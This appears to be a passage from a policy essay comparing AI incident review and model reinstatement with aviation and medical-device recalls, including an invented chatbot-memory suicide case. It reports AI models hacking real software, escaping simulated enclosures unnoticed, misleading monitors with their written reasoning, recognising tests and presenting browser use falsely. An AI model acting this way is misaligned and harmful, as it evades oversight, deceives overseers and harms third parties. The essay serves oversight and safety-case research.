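Anthropic did find a kind of training that seemed to help. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, and the training for one included impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the other version's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The version trained without the tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more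 usable, so Anthropic released it.

The company now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake. When it finished training a half-trained Mythos 5 with a wider range of such tasks, the severity of the model's biased reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

Retraining can therefore reduce a fault, but it alters the same weights that produce everything else the model does. Fitting larger de-icing boots to an ATR, by contrast, did not change how its rudder worked. After retraining, a reviewer has to recheck behaviour unrelated to the failure, and the old record of safe use counts for less. A repair to the ordinary software around the model, such as the code that decides which files it can open, is much easier to inspect.

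### Barriers against actions and words

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. A network block does not depend on the model behaving well, just as the Therac-25's independent shutdown did not depend on the machine's software working correctly.

Harmful words are harder to block than a dose of radiation, which a circuit can measure, because whether a sentence is dangerous depends on who is reading it. Developers therefore use a second AI model as a monitor, and it may make the same mistake as the first. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the worst incident, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic hid that reasoning from it.

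A monitor that sees only a model's actions can miss escapes. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test of such a monitor by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the weakest simulated enclosure, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempted escapes succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The institute tested a version with its safeguards off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

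### When the model recognises the test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) also gives reason to doubt the tests themselves. It reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

If ice builds up in the wrong place on an ATR's wing, the aileron moves, whether the ice came from a cloud or from an icing tanker during a test. The test pilots, however, knew what was coming, which weakened the icing tests because it could change how they reacted. With an AI model, the system under test may itself behave differently because it is being tested.

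This limits what more testing can achieve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer gives a repair a 50% chance of having worked. If it failed, the reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model will recognise every test and behave well in it, and that otherwise a long series of tests will certainly expose the fault. If the series finds no fault, the chance that the repair worked rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%. Another million tests of the same kind would leave it at 83%, whereas under the zero-failure rule for miles or flight hours, every further clean mile or hour adds some evidence.

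The 96% figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in 96% of cases, or even that it concluded it was in a test. Anthropic has looked more directly for an effect on behaviour by examining the model's internal activity. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found signs that recognising a test had shaped a real choice, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

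Research on other models is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two experiments that added or removed models' thoughts about being tested. Doing so changed how often models acted covertly in one experiment, but had little effect on the answers of openly available models in the other. Asking a model whether it noticed the test is not enough either, since Anthropic acknowledged in its documentation for Mythos 5 that such awareness is "not always verbalized".

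A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. When Anthropic recreated the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated, so it might have held back on the real internet. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests.

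Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Their advice is sound for decisions about reinstatement, although a passed test is a much weaker reason to turn a function back on than a failed test is to keep it off.

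### What real use can add

Tests of AI models are easy to tell from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. In every group of ordinary tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the runs as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It gave that label to only 5.38% of real conversations.

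An alternative developed at OpenAI is to take real conversations with an older model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. Graders then count the bad replies. In these replays, signs that the model recognized it was being tested were within a factor of 2.6 of their level in real use. The method also yields a prediction that outsiders could check after release, which they could not do with most of the evidence for the 737 MAX.

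The predictions were useful but rough, generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst one for GPT-5.4 was for how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

Rare failures are a bigger problem. If a catastrophic reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including one. The method also replaces only one reply, so it cannot show how a model and a person might influence each other over months, which is what worried the families suing Character.AI and OpenAI.

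Developers can also search the records of what their models have done. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of unexpected internet access. Such transcripts are a far more complete record than any airline has of its pilots' decisions. Anthropic's earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents.

### Weights that cannot come back

A staged return is easier for an AI service than for an aircraft. The company can turn a function on for 1% of users, compare them with everyone else, and turn it off again within a day.

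This works only if the company runs the model itself. Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. The developer can delete its own files and publish a corrected version, but it cannot find out who has the old one or make them delete it. The FDA could order Baxter to recall and destroy its Colleague pumps because somebody could physically collect them. People can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards.

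A regulator could still ban companies from offering the old model as a service, which would keep it from most ordinary users. But publication can't be undone for everyone else, so the evidence that would normally support bringing a model back has to exist before it is published.

When a model's weights are published, investigators can reproduce a failure without asking permission. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied such models and found that different measures of whether a model recognizes a test were only weakly correlated, so a reviewer should not rely on a single score.

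### Reviewers who need an invitation

OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, work on its premises to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR planned a two-day visit at the end of July, but its staff returned twice in August, the second time because they had pointed out gaps in the data (METR, 2026). Redwood Research reports that OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

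METR wants reviewers to have more than this when they look for a root cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants them to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they could also see what happens when parts of that data are removed. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and to let employees share confidential information.

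A reviewer could have full data on an AI model, but only if the company agrees. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Boeing, by contrast, could not have refused FAA review and still flown the MAX.

### Safety cases for AI

California already asks new self-driving companies for a *safety case*, an organised argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim, such as that adults can safely use a certain chatbot, depends on narrower claims, each with its own evidence. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Since 2024 researchers have drafted them for AI, often arguing that a model isn't capable of a particular harm or that safeguards would contain it.

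In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that most of these drafts are called safety cases but don't follow the method. The drafts focus on release and treat a model as safe because its developer has found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, they write, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want AI safety cases to cover a system from its first design to its retirement.

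The example of Mythos 5 supports their criticism. The drop in its test scores before release looked like ordinary variation, so a case based on those scores would probably have passed. A case that covered training would have had to explain why Anthropic left out the tasks that taught the model to accept failure.

Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection by Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe may indeed stop looking for reasons why it isn't, and safety engineers call the result "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is based on a search for hazards. That is a good answer only if somebody other than the developer checks that the search took place.

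*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that safety cases in aviation and nuclear power assume clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that modern AI has none of these. The paper proposes reusable templates for AI, which would make cases easier to compare but could not supply missing evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines how doubts about each part of an argument should affect confidence in its main claim.

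In practice, the nearest thing to a safety case may be a developer's risk report. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic admits errors in its own training, monitoring and evaluation. Anthropic had also set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before employees could use the model as an agent, but the tests missed its most concerning behaviour, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of the company's assessment.

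### Is aviation's way too slow?

An AI company could object that a reinstatement process like aviation's would outlast an AI model's useful life. The 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during one of the UK institute's tests in July 2026, and by November Anthropic had produced two successors. A review as long as the 737 MAX's grounding would have ended in 2028, when nobody would still want the model.

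This is a good argument against reviewing each version from the beginning, but replacing a model does not by itself fix the fault. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found out why its models kept mentioning goblins, and GPT-5.5 mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4. If the habit had been dangerous, retiring GPT-5.4 would not have removed the danger.

A better approach is to attach the conditions to the function and make each successor meet them. Anthropic has done part of this by adding recreations of the 2026 incidents to the standard tests it runs before release. The aviation model can also work quickly. The ATR was flying in icing conditions again after 33 days, under strict limits and with a deadline for new hardware.

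### A file for a chatbot's memory

In this invented case, a chatbot saves notes about each user and consults them in later conversations. A man who has used it for seven months dies by suicide. In the third month, he asked it to stop suggesting helplines, and it saved this as a preference. After that, it rarely suggested any help, even in his last week. The company turns off memory for everyone, so the fallback is the same chatbot without notes.

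Memory is a plausible cause. In a comment on OpenAI's account of its flattering GPT-4o update, Willison (2025) thought that ChatGPT's memory might have contributed, though OpenAI had not shown that it was the cause.

A reviewer deciding whether memory can return would need the following file.

| Item | Contents | Can current methods supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | Every conversation, and the notes as they stood each day | Yes, if the company kept them |
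| Reproduced failure | Reruns of the last week with all the notes, with none, and without the helpline note | Yes for the chatbot's replies; no for whether they caused the death |
| Cause in training | Why the model gave a saved preference more weight than signs of danger | Seldom |
| Repair | Software that deletes such notes and refuses to save new ones | Yes, for kinds of note that somebody has thought of |
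| Independent barrier | A separate detector of suicidal thinking that can bring in crisis support | Partly |
| Tests in the conditions that failed | Conversations lasting months with a user who is getting worse | Partly, with simulated users |
| Side effects | A comparison of the chatbot's other behaviour before and after the repair | Only for behaviour that somebody measures |
| Staged return | The size of each stage, the warning events to count, and a rule for stopping | Yes |
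| Outside review | Access to the model, the staff and everything above | Yes, if the company agrees or the law requires it |
| Rule for successors | The same reruns and tests before any new model gets memory | Yes |

The record is useful because today's systems store memories as text that people can read. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) warns that future systems may store memories in forms that are harder to interpret.

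Suppose the chatbot fails to offer help in 70 of 100 reruns with all the notes, 12 of 100 without the helpline note, and 10 of 100 with no notes. The reviewer could then be fairly sure that the helpline note caused most of the failures, and could choose a repair even if nobody ever found out why training produced a model that used the note this way.

The detector should read the user's messages but not the notes, since Anthropic's monitor did much better when it couldn't see the reasoning that had misled it. Protecting a user is still not as simple as cutting off a radiation beam, because ending a conversation with someone in crisis may harm them, much as an infusion pump can harm a patient by stopping.

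For the staged return, suppose one conversation in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thinking. To show with 95% confidence that the chatbot fails to offer help in fewer than one in 1,000 such conversations, the company would need 3,000 of them without a failure, or about 6 million conversations in all. A service with a million conversations a day would need 600 days with memory on for 1% of its users, or 60 days with 10%. The company could start at 1% to catch gross faults, but it would need a larger stage to show in a reasonable time that the failure rate is that low.

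The long tests are the weakest evidence. A simulated user may not resemble a desperate person, the model may recognise the simulation, and no company should run the experiment on people at risk. The reviewer could reasonably let memory return for practical matters, such as a user's projects or diet, and keep it off for anything about mood or health. However, the chatbot would then be unable to follow up in the morning on a crisis from the night before.
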